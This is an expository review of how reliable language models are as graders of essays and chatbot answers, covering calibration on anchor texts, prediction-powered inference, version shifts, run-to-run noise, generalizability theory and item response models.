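The models do not seem to have been equally strict with all the Portuguese essays, so adding a constant to their marks would not correct them. On average, they gave the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points more than human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less.

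Much of that pattern could be regression to the mean. Suppose that the average human mark is 500, that the human marks have a reliability of 0.7, and that a model grader gives every essay its true score. Essays with a human mark of 800 are partly good and partly lucky, and their true scores average 500 + 0.7 × 300 = 710. The model would give them an average of 710 and look 90 points too strict. Essays with a human mark of 200 have true scores that average 290, so the model would look 90 points too lenient on those.

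The English essays were marked by two human raters, so Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting them by one rater's marks and comparing the models with the other rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting. On two of the four tasks, all 11 models were still relatively stricter with the better essays. A third task showed no such pattern. On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the models were typically more generous to the better essays. Strictness therefore depends on essay quality, but the relationship varies by task. The Portuguese essays have no second human mark, so Sunkavalli treats the figures of 62 and 216 points as upper bounds.

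*Comparing English Essay Scoring* tested two models against human raters on 1,244 essays by non-native speakers and likewise found systematic discrepancies at the extremes of the scale. This finding needs the same check before anyone concludes that models penalise the best writers.

### Calibration on anchor texts

To calibrate a grader, a user has it score anchor texts that already have trusted human scores, works out how the two sets of scores relate, and applies the result to new texts. Sunkavalli compared three ways of doing this on the Portuguese essays. The comparison used 100 randomly drawn anchors and measured the remaining error on 400 other essays, and it was repeated 200 times. The typical error in the table is the average over the models. The last two columns give the share of all essays that Nova Lite put on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600.

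| Calibration | What it does | Typical error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | Adds the average gap between the human and model scores | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | Uses a straight line, so it can also stretch or compress the scale | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | Replaces each model score with the human score at the same percentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

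Ten anchors were enough to reduce the error to 167 with a mean offset, and 30 reduced it to 162. The difference between the offset and linear methods is within the uncertainty of the estimates.

The error is still large after calibration. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average mark would produce a typical error of about 180. On average, the uncalibrated models did worse than that, and the calibrated ones did only moderately better. Part of the remaining error must come from the websites' marks, and calibrating the models cannot remove it.

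Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of the equipercentile method to overfitting, meaning that it follows chance features of the anchors too closely. The numbers suggest a simpler reason. The method makes the model's marks as spread out as the human marks, and with a correlation of about 0.52 this alone produces an error of

$$180 \times \sqrt{2(1 - 0.52)} \approx 176$$

however many anchors there are. The straight line with the smallest possible error gives $180 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.52^2} \approx 154$, the same as the result in the table. It achieves this by pulling every mark towards the average, so few essays receive a very high or a very low one. A teacher who wants to avoid large errors and an examiner who wants the right number of top marks could reasonably choose different methods.

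Nova Lite failed most of the good essays before the mean offset was applied. Afterwards, it wrongly passed some essays and wrongly failed others, and it still misclassified 26% of all essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models, even after calibration, should decide passes and fails unaided. Uncalibrated models did even worse in the same exercise on one English task, which used the second rater's marks as the standard and a pass mark of 4 out of 6. They wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

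Anchors are useful only for the task and rubric they come from. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five sub-scores on the same Portuguese essays, some models became up to 0.79 standard deviations stricter and others up to 0.41 more lenient.

### Correcting an average

Many users of model graders need only an overall figure. An AI developer, for example, may want to know what share of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. A small sample of human verdicts can correct the grader's estimate of that share, even when the grader makes many mistakes.

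Suppose a chatbot has given 10,000 answers and people judge a random 200 of them. On these 200, the model grader passes 72% and people pass 62%, so the grader's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high. The grader passes 70% of the other 9,800 answers, and subtracting the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 60%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

The 10 points are the difference between the share of the sample that the grader wrongly passed and the share it wrongly failed. The grader may have wrongly passed 15% and wrongly failed 5%, or wrongly passed 30% and wrongly failed 20%, and the correction would be the same. The correction also doesn't show which of the 9,800 verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help a student who received one of them.

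The mistakes do make the estimate less precise. In the case of 15% and 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 6.1 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 6.7, so adding 9,800 model verdicts narrows the margin only slightly. In the case of 30% and 20%, the margin grows to 9.7 points, and the user would do better to ignore the grader. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader's verdicts less weight when they predict the human ones poorly.

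Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They took 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three rivals, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders, and revealed the human choice for a random 10% of the comparisons. They repeated the random draw 1,000 times. In some cases, none of the uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true win rate. This happened with both graders when the rival was Qwen3-235B. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should.

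But these intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, too wide to show which chatbot people preferred, since all three true win rates lay between 0.45 and 0.52. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human choices alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. Although the two graders were accurate enough for their results to be corrected, they were apparently not accurate enough to make the estimates more precise than the human choices alone would.

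Another approach estimates the grader's error rates and corrects for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Noisy but Valid* to test whether a chatbot's failure rate is below a limit. If the limit is 25%, and the grader flags 90% of real failures and 10% of good answers, it would flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of the answers of a chatbot exactly at the limit. A developer who knew both error rates exactly and had 10,000 verdicts from the grader could certify the chatbot, with a 5% risk of error, if the grader flagged fewer than 29.2% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 24%.

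In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates. With 100 human labels, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the threshold to 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. A test with the 100 human labels alone would require about 18%, so the grader's 10,000 verdicts add little benefit when its error rates are this uncertain.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error-rate correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference when the grader is imperfect. In their Chatbot Arena data, its intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them close to useless. However, prediction-powered inference needs human labels for a random sample of the texts in question, and a sample of difficult or suspicious cases would give the wrong correction. The error-rate method remains valid when the labeled sample has a different mix of good and bad answers, as long as the grader's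 error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) lists this kind of robustness among the benefits of its own estimator.

### When the grader changes

A calibration holds only for the model version that produced the scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite, and Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3 70B.

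If a school graded with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, its students' writing would appear to decline by 0.74 standard deviations even if it had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), changed measurably in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same, which would have made the shifts hard to notice.

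A check that takes less work is to have the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and test whether the average difference is zero. Comparing each essay with itself removes differences in quality between essays, so fewer essays are needed. If the differences have a standard deviation of 80 points, which is within the range that Sunkavalli observed, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 18. A shift of 133 points is then easy to detect, but a shift of 19 points is not. In simulations, this check caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. The essays need no human marks, but the old version's scores must already be on file, because the provider may withdraw that version, as happened with Sonnet 4.

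All of Sunkavalli's models ran on one company's servers, so some of the shifts could come from the software that runs the models. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out by using downloadable models with fixed weights. They had older and newer versions of three models score up to 348 machine-learning research proposals and found a different kind of change in each model.

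- Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, both on 48 anchor proposals and on the rest. The change was mostly one of level, which calibration can largely correct on average.
- Gemma 4 was on average only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 outside the anchors, a difference that could be chance. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because human reviewers' scores defined the thirds and only the two models' scores entered the comparison.
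- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones to some extent.

A check on the average score would probably miss the change in Gemma, and no calibration could repair the one in Mistral. Zhang and Yang therefore propose making about 200 test calls on anchor texts before each switch to a new version. Under their rule, the user rejects the new version if its scores bunch on one value. If the order of the texts has changed more than it would when the same version scores them again, the user either rescores everything or keeps the old version. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, calibration is enough. Zhang and Yang set the cutoffs after seeing much of their data, though the rule also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of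 versions. In one pair, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchor texts and 0.73 on the wider set.

Newer Qwen models also graded more leniently, contrary to the common belief that newer models are harsher. Newer or larger models are not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, mostly on pairs of answers with known human preferences or correct verdicts. Of 18 comparisons between models adjacent in size or release, only two showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the next largest, with 4 billion. On LLMBar, a collection designed to mislead graders, the smaller model's accuracy was 46%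 and the larger model's was 62%.

In these comparisons, each MiniMax release was within 2.2 percentage points of the one before it. On PandaLM, another of the collections, the largest Qwen3 model was less accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%). Each collection contains between 419 and about 2,000 usable pairs, so gains of a point or two could easily have gone undetected.

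## Whether the same text would get the same score again

Even if the version never changes, a model grader may give an essay a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Tuesday. The simplest check is to repeat the request with the same text, instruction, model and settings. This changes only the noise, *E*, in the earlier sum of score parts. A harder check is to change something that should not matter, such as the wording of the instruction or the choice between two good models. That also changes the severity, *S*, and the disagreement over this particular text, *D*. A grader can do well on the first check and much worse on the second.

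### Repeating an identical request

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, at lower temperatures it shifts probability toward the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. Suppose a model gives the score 4 a probability of 60% and the score 3 a probability of 40%. It will return a 3 on 40% of runs at temperature 1, on 31% at temperature 0.5 and never at temperature 0. The grader therefore looks perfectly consistent at temperature 0, even though the model gave the other score a 40% probability.

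In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of chatbot answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate here is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict on a question, whereas Norman and colleagues used the term for verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. The average flip rate was 13.3% for one model and 13.9% for the other, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each model gave the same verdict in nearly every run on many questions, but had a flip rate above 20% on eight. At a flip rate of 20%, two runs on the same question disagree 32% of the time.

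The questions were a deliberately hard test. The paired answers were about equally good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a changed verdict often meant switching from one good answer to another. Verdicts should change less often when one answer is obviously better.

At temperature 0 the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, although GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computers, where rounding differences and the grouping of requests can change a result slightly. Position bias could also be a cause, because the experiment randomised the order of the two answers from run to run, and a grader that always chose the first answer would split about evenly. If the order also varied at temperature 0, the requests were not identical.

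A user can reduce the noise by taking a majority vote over several runs. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Agreement reached 90% with a vote over three runs and 95% with 11. The 15 least stable questions required 15 runs to reach 90%. Voting only identifies the verdict this model tends to give under this instruction, and that verdict may be wrong.

Sunkavalli had eleven of the models mark some of the Portuguese essays at temperature 0 as well as at the study's usual 0.7. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance in marks, depending on the model. But no model's average mark moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so lowering the temperature makes a grader more consistent but barely changes how strict it is.

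### Changing the instruction or the model

Yagubyan also wrote a second instruction with the same meaning and ran both versions 20 times on ten of the questions. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases (two of ten for GPT-4o-mini and three of ten for GPT-4.1-mini). Chance probably explains some of these changes, since even the majority of 20 runs can change on a close question. However, in the main experiment a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. The second instruction also asked the model to work step by step, so the two versions differed in more than wording.

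Changing the model had a similar effect. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. Each verdict came from 50 runs, so most of the disagreement would remain even with more runs.

With so few questions and two models from one company, the exact percentages don't mean much, but they suggest that a user who repeats only the identical request will miss much of the variation. Measuring all of it at once requires an experiment in which several models score the same texts several times under each of several instructions, and a method for separating the variation due to the model, the instructions and repetition.

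### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, does this. It first asks the tester to say which changes ought to make no difference. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to model graders, with texts as the thing to measure and wordings, models and runs as the conditions that vary. In slightly changed notation, the score of text *t* under wording *w* from model *m* on run *r* is

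$$X_{twmr} = \mu + \nu_t + \nu_w + \nu_m + \nu_{tw} + \nu_{tm} + \nu_{wm} + \nu_{twm} + \nu_r$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the overall average score. The term $\nu_t$ is how far this text's average score over all acceptable wordings and models lies above or below $\mu$, and it reflects the text's quality plus any irrelevant influence that the wordings and models share. The terms $\nu_w$, $\nu_m$ and $\nu_{wm}$ are differences in severity, which shift the scores of all texts together. The terms $\nu_{tw}$, $\nu_{tm}$ and $\nu_{twm}$ are disagreements about particular texts, and $\nu_r$ is the noise of a single run.

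Each term has a variance, called a variance component, which the analyst estimates from the scores. For example, if one model's average score over all the texts is lower than another's, that difference contributes to $\sigma^2_m$. If the two models have the same average but rank the texts differently, the difference in ranking contributes to $\sigma^2_{tm}$.

Averaging over several wordings, models and runs shrinks the errors, each by the number of times the design samples its source. For scores that only have to rank texts, reliability is the generalizability coefficient:

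$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_t}{\sigma^2_t + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{tw}}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{tm}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{twm}}{n_w n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_r}{n_w n_m n_r}}$$

Here $n_w$, $n_m$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of wordings, models and runs per combination. Severity is not in the formula because it does not change the order of the texts. For comparisons with a pass mark, the dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, adds $\sigma^2_w/n_w$, $\sigma^2_m/n_m$ and $\sigma^2_{wm}/(n_w n_m)$ to the denominator, so it can never be higher than the coefficient for ranking.

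The formulas don't define which wordings of the instruction are acceptable, and a claim of reliability is stronger when it covers a wider range of them. Kishore keeps the rubric fixed and varies only details such as the order of its descriptions or the role the instruction assigns to the model. On this view, an instruction that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Hardy and Kim allowed more variation in their study of lesson ratings. They treated a plain instruction, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one imitating the retrieval of background material as samples of common practice.

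### A worked example with simulated data

Kishore illustrates the method with simulated scores. The imaginary texts are 120 written requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three models score each request from 0 to 5 under four wordings, five times per combination, which makes 7,200 scores. Kishore chose the sizes of the variance components before generating the data, so the example shows how the arithmetic works but not how large the components are in practice. The analysis recovered these estimates:

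| Source of variance | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Severity of wordings | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Severity of models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Severity of particular wording–model pairs | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Wordings disagree about texts | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Models disagree about texts | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wording–model pairs disagree about texts | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs | 0.108 | 6.7% |

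The usual check takes one model with one wording and compares its five runs. Krippendorff's alpha for the 12 combinations was between 0.91 and 0.94, with a median of 0.93, which most researchers would call excellent. The components explain this figure. When only the run changes, every disagreement about texts repeats itself and counts as part of the signal:

$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} \approx 0.93$$

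If another wording or model would have been just as acceptable, those three disagreements are errors. The coefficient for ranking texts from a single score is then 1.089 divided by the same total, or 0.74. For absolute scores it is 0.67. Other designs do better:

| Wordings × models × runs | Scores per text | Coefficient for ranking | Coefficient for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
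| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Running one model five times costs five times as much as running it once but raises the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 0.80, because more runs reduce only the last of the four error terms. Adding a second model reduces three of the terms, including the largest, and adding a second wording also reduces three. Kishore recommends spreading a fixed budget over both models and wordings. By the same formula, one wording given to four models would reach 0.89 for ranking, slightly better than two wordings given to two models, so in this example adding models helps most.

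A school that will only ever use three particular models can treat them as fixed. The aim is then to measure the average score those three models would give a text, and the reliability of the 4 × 3 × 1 design rises from 0.93 to 0.98 for ranking and from 0.90 to 0.96 for absolute scores. Both sets of figures are correct, but the higher ones apply only to scores from these three models, not to the score a text would get from competent models in general.

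Three models are also too few to estimate how much models vary in general. The estimate for the severity of models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Wordings are easy to add, and Kishore suggests six to ten. Kishore also built a reward for length into all the models' scores, which raised the variance of the texts and hence the coefficients.

### Variance in real essay marks

Sunkavalli estimated variance components from the marks the 12 models gave the Portuguese essays. The last column shows the square root of each component, which is the typical size of the effect in points out of 1,000.

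| Source of variance | Estimate | Share of total | Typical size in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay topics | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Severity of models | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Models disagree about topics | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Models disagree about essays | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Runs | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

These figures are much like Kishore's invented ones. If differences between topics count as real differences between essays, the coefficient for repeated runs of the same model is 0.91. With one run of any one model, the coefficient is 0.72 for ranking essays and 0.60 for absolute marks. Averaging three runs of one model would raise the ranking coefficient to 0.77, while averaging one run from each of three models would raise it to 0.89. The two options cost about the same if the models have similar prices.

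The biggest difference from the simulated example is severity, which accounts for a sixth of the variance here. The figure of 0.72 is somewhat high because these marks all come from one wording of the rubric, so any effect of the wording that all the models share is counted as variance between essays.

The models in this study achieved consistency more easily than accuracy. At temperature 0.7, nine of the twelve models repeated their own marks with a dependability of at least 0.80 from a single run, and the other three needed two runs. But on three of the four English tasks, the best model was further from the human marks than two trained raters were from each other. On the fourth, for which pupils wrote long narratives, one model had a typical error of 2.63 points, slightly less than the 2.74 between the raters.

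Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, also estimated the components for human raters. Two human raters and seven models scored stories and emails by 30 learners of Chinese, apparently the same texts that Jiao and colleagues examined with the Rasch model. They were measuring students rather than texts, so they also examined whether a student who did well on one task would do well on another.

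| What changes | Humans, stories | Humans, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| The rater and the task | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

These are coefficients for one rater and one task. The top row corresponds to the correlation between two raters that most studies report. In the bottom row, the task changes as well as the rater, and every figure falls sharply. The figures for emails fall the most, because a student's performance varied more from one email to the next than from one story to the next. If each student writes two stories and two emails and two raters mark them all, the coefficient for the combined score is 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with models.

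The models' main weakness was that they disagreed about how well particular students had done on particular tasks. The component for this disagreement was 0.31 for stories and 0.40 for emails, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the human raters. It also includes run-to-run noise and anything else the analysis could not assign. Most of the models had similar average severity, as Jiao and colleagues found, but they still ranked the students differently.

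Adding models didn't always improve reliability. For emails, one human rater and two models were less reliable than one human and one model, because a simple average of three gives the models two-thirds of the weight. The sample is small, so all these estimates are rough. The models also varied in quality, from ChatGPT 3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a panel of current models might agree more closely.

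### An item response approach

Generalizability theory treats a score of 4 as exactly one more than a 3, and it describes wordings as a group without showing which of them causes trouble. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a relative of the Rasch model that avoids both limitations. In this graded response model, the probability that text *t* gets a score of at least *k* under wording *w* is

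$$P(X_{tw} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_w(\theta_t - \beta_{wk})}}$$

The quality of the text is $\theta_t$. The threshold $\beta_{wk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring *k* or better. The discrimination $\alpha_w$ is how sharply the scores separate texts on either side of that threshold. Each wording has its own thresholds and discrimination, but a text's quality is the same under all of them.

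Choi and colleagues tested four versions of each instruction: the original, one with typos in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. These changes are far smaller than Kishore's. Seven models used them at temperature 0 to score summaries, chatbot conversations, answers and images. The researchers fitted the equation to each model separately and calculated two measures.

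To calculate prompt consistency, $C_V$, the researchers take one version of the instruction and find how much the estimated quality varies among texts that received the same score. They average this over the possible scores and repeat the calculation for the other versions. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of the four results divided by their mean, and they accept values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability, $\rho$, is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates, and should be at least 0.7.

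No model met the limits for both consistency and marginal reliability on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, $C_V$ was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, so a few typing errors or synonyms can greatly change one model's scores while barely affecting another's. Scores for images had high marginal reliability (0.80 to 0.96) but failed the consistency limit in every case, with $C_V$ from 0.16 to 1.32. More detailed instructions usually made scores for chatbot conversations more consistent.

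$C_V$ may not detect a change in severity. If a new wording lowered every score by exactly one point, texts that had shared a score would still share one, and $C_V$ would be zero. A user with a pass mark should also check the thresholds. As in the Rasch model, an error that a language model makes under all four versions becomes part of the estimated quality.

### How the choice of texts changes reliability

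Choi and colleagues write that a model with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that marginal reliability also depends on how much the texts differ. Every reliability coefficient in this section is the variance of the texts (or students) divided by that variance plus error variance. Replacing a mixed set of texts with a set of similar ones therefore lowers the coefficient, even if the grader makes the same errors. Psychometricians call this range restriction, and their textbooks covered it by 1950.

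When the two models in Yagubyan's study scored each answer separately, differences between answers made up only 55% of the variance in the scores, and Yagubyan calls the weaker model's reliability poor to moderate. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. But nearly all the answers were excellent, so their average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.67. If the quality of the answers had a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise stayed the same, differences between answers would make up 92% of the variance.

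Zhu tested this on texts for which the correct verdicts were certain. A program assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions from prepared sentences, and each question had a checklist of ten points that an answer might contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each point was present. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on those answers were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. The model credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked 0.1% of those present.

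From these verdicts Zhu calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, a standard measure of reliability for tests with yes-or-no items:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

*K* is the number of checklist points, $p_j$ is the share of answers that get credit for point *j*, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that contain one point tend to contain the others too. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors, so it does not measure how reliably the model grades.

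The near-perfect match is partly luck. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this model's errors tended to fall in the same answers, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.07. Zhu's simulations show more clearly that KR-20 depends on how much the answers vary as well as on the grader's error rate. With the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each point, and 0.68 when that chance varied from 10% to 90% between answers. A grader with a 20% error rate could have a slightly higher KR-20 than one with a 10% error rate (0.457 against 0.451) if the answers it graded varied more.

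Two statistics designed for pass marks were misleading in a similar way. With a pass mark of five points, the model correctly passed or failed 92.8% of the answers, but the dependability index was 0.60 and the Livingston–Lewis estimate of accuracy was 0.81. Computed from the correct verdicts, the two statistics would have been 0.54 and 0.78. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. The Livingston–Lewis method treats the ten points as a sample and estimates whether an answer would still pass if the checklist contained other points, which has little to do with the grader.

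Zhu's objection is convincing against a fixed limit such as 0.7. In Choi and colleagues' results, all seven models had coefficients between 0.34 and 0.53 on a yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. When every model falls short, the cause could easily be the replies or the scale. For three other criteria, the researchers replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, and the same models' marginal reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. The objection is weaker when several models score the same texts on the same scale, because differences between their coefficients can't come from the texts alone. Even so, a model whose errors cluster can get a higher coefficient than a more accurate one.

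The coefficients from Kishore's and Sunkavalli's data also depend on the texts, so it helps to report the errors in points beside them. For a class of very similar writers, Sunkavalli's 43 points of run-to-run noise and 59 points of disagreement between models would stay roughly the same, but the coefficient of 0.72 would change.

### Which data each claim needs

A claim about reliability needs data in which the relevant condition varies. Zhu has a table matching questions about graders with the evidence each question requires. The version below adds the conditions from the other studies.

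| Claim | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| The same request would give the same score | Repeated runs at the temperature the user will work with |
| The wording of the instruction hardly matters | The same texts scored under several wordings with the same meaning |
| Another good model would give a similar score | The same texts scored by several models |
| The student would do as well on another task | Several texts from each student |
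| The checklist points rank answers consistently | One set of verdicts, from which KR-20 follows |
| The grader's decisions to pass or fail are correct | Trusted verdicts on the same texts |

Comparing scores across different wordings of the prompt can measure reliability even when a model gives identical scores on every run, in which case repeated runs would yield a meaningless 1.00. But the comparison needs more than a handful of wordings, because a single study with only a few can give a misleading estimate. Zhu simulated 200 studies in which such a model graded 210 answers under three wordings. The dependability coefficient averaged 0.87, but the middle 90% of the studies ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

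*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers how accurately models answer benchmark questions, not how they grade. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on all similar questions that the benchmark might have contained, much as Kishore distinguishes three particular models from models in general. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the margin of error is wider for accuracy on all similar questions, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions in general. NIST asks evaluators to state which of the two accuracies they are estimating.

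## Halo between sub-scores and the use of rating categories

Many graders return several marks for each text. A teacher might ask for separate marks for organisation, grammar and argument, so that students know what to work on. If an essay gets a 4 for all three, it may be equally good in each respect, or the grader may have based all three marks on one overall impression.

As with human raters, some of the correlation between sub-scores is genuine, because the skills themselves are correlated and the criteria overlap, and the rest is halo error.

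### Correlations that overall quality does not explain

To separate halo from real differences in essay quality, psychometricians usually predict each sub-score with a many-facet Rasch model and subtract the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. The prediction already accounts for the fact that a good essay should score well on everything. But if a grader likes an essay more than the rest of the panel does, and this raises all its sub-scores, its residuals will all be positive.

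In this invented example, graders A and B give the same marks for organisation but different marks for grammar.

| Essay | Organisation, predicted | Organisation, A and B | Grammar, predicted | Grammar, A | Grammar, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

Grader A's residuals are +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5 for organisation and +0.5, −0.5, +1 and −1 for grammar. These correlate at 0.80. Grader B's grammar residuals are −0.5, +0.5, +1 and −1, and they are uncorrelated with the organisation residuals. Grader B's raw marks for the two criteria still correlate at 0.71, because the better essays are better at both, while grader A's correlate at 0.95.

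The method assumes a single overall quality, so if organisation and argument improve together for a reason that doesn't affect grammar, their residuals will correlate even without halo. It also misses halo that the whole panel shares, which leaves no residual because the method treats it as quality.

### Whether the overall verdict follows from the sub-scores

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. A model grader compares each chatbot's answer with a baseline model's answer. It judges the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict in the same reply. Each judgment is on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

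The researchers tested how well the five sub-scores predict the overall verdict:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison *i*, $f_{ij}$ is the sub-score on criterion *j*, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They also tried a version with squares and products of the sub-scores. The table shows the share of the variance in overall verdicts that the better of the two versions left unexplained. This share would be zero for a grader that always averaged its sub-scores.

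| Grader | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many graders do not follow their own rubric, but their instruction tells the grader to decide how much each criterion matters for the question at hand. If answer A is more accurate and answer B is better written, a grader following this instruction might prefer A for a question about tax law and B for a request for a poem. An equation with fixed weights cannot predict both verdicts. The DeepSeek figures may also be too high because 13% to 17% of that model's sub-scores were unreadable, and the researchers counted unreadable judgments as ties. The models tested are also old by now.

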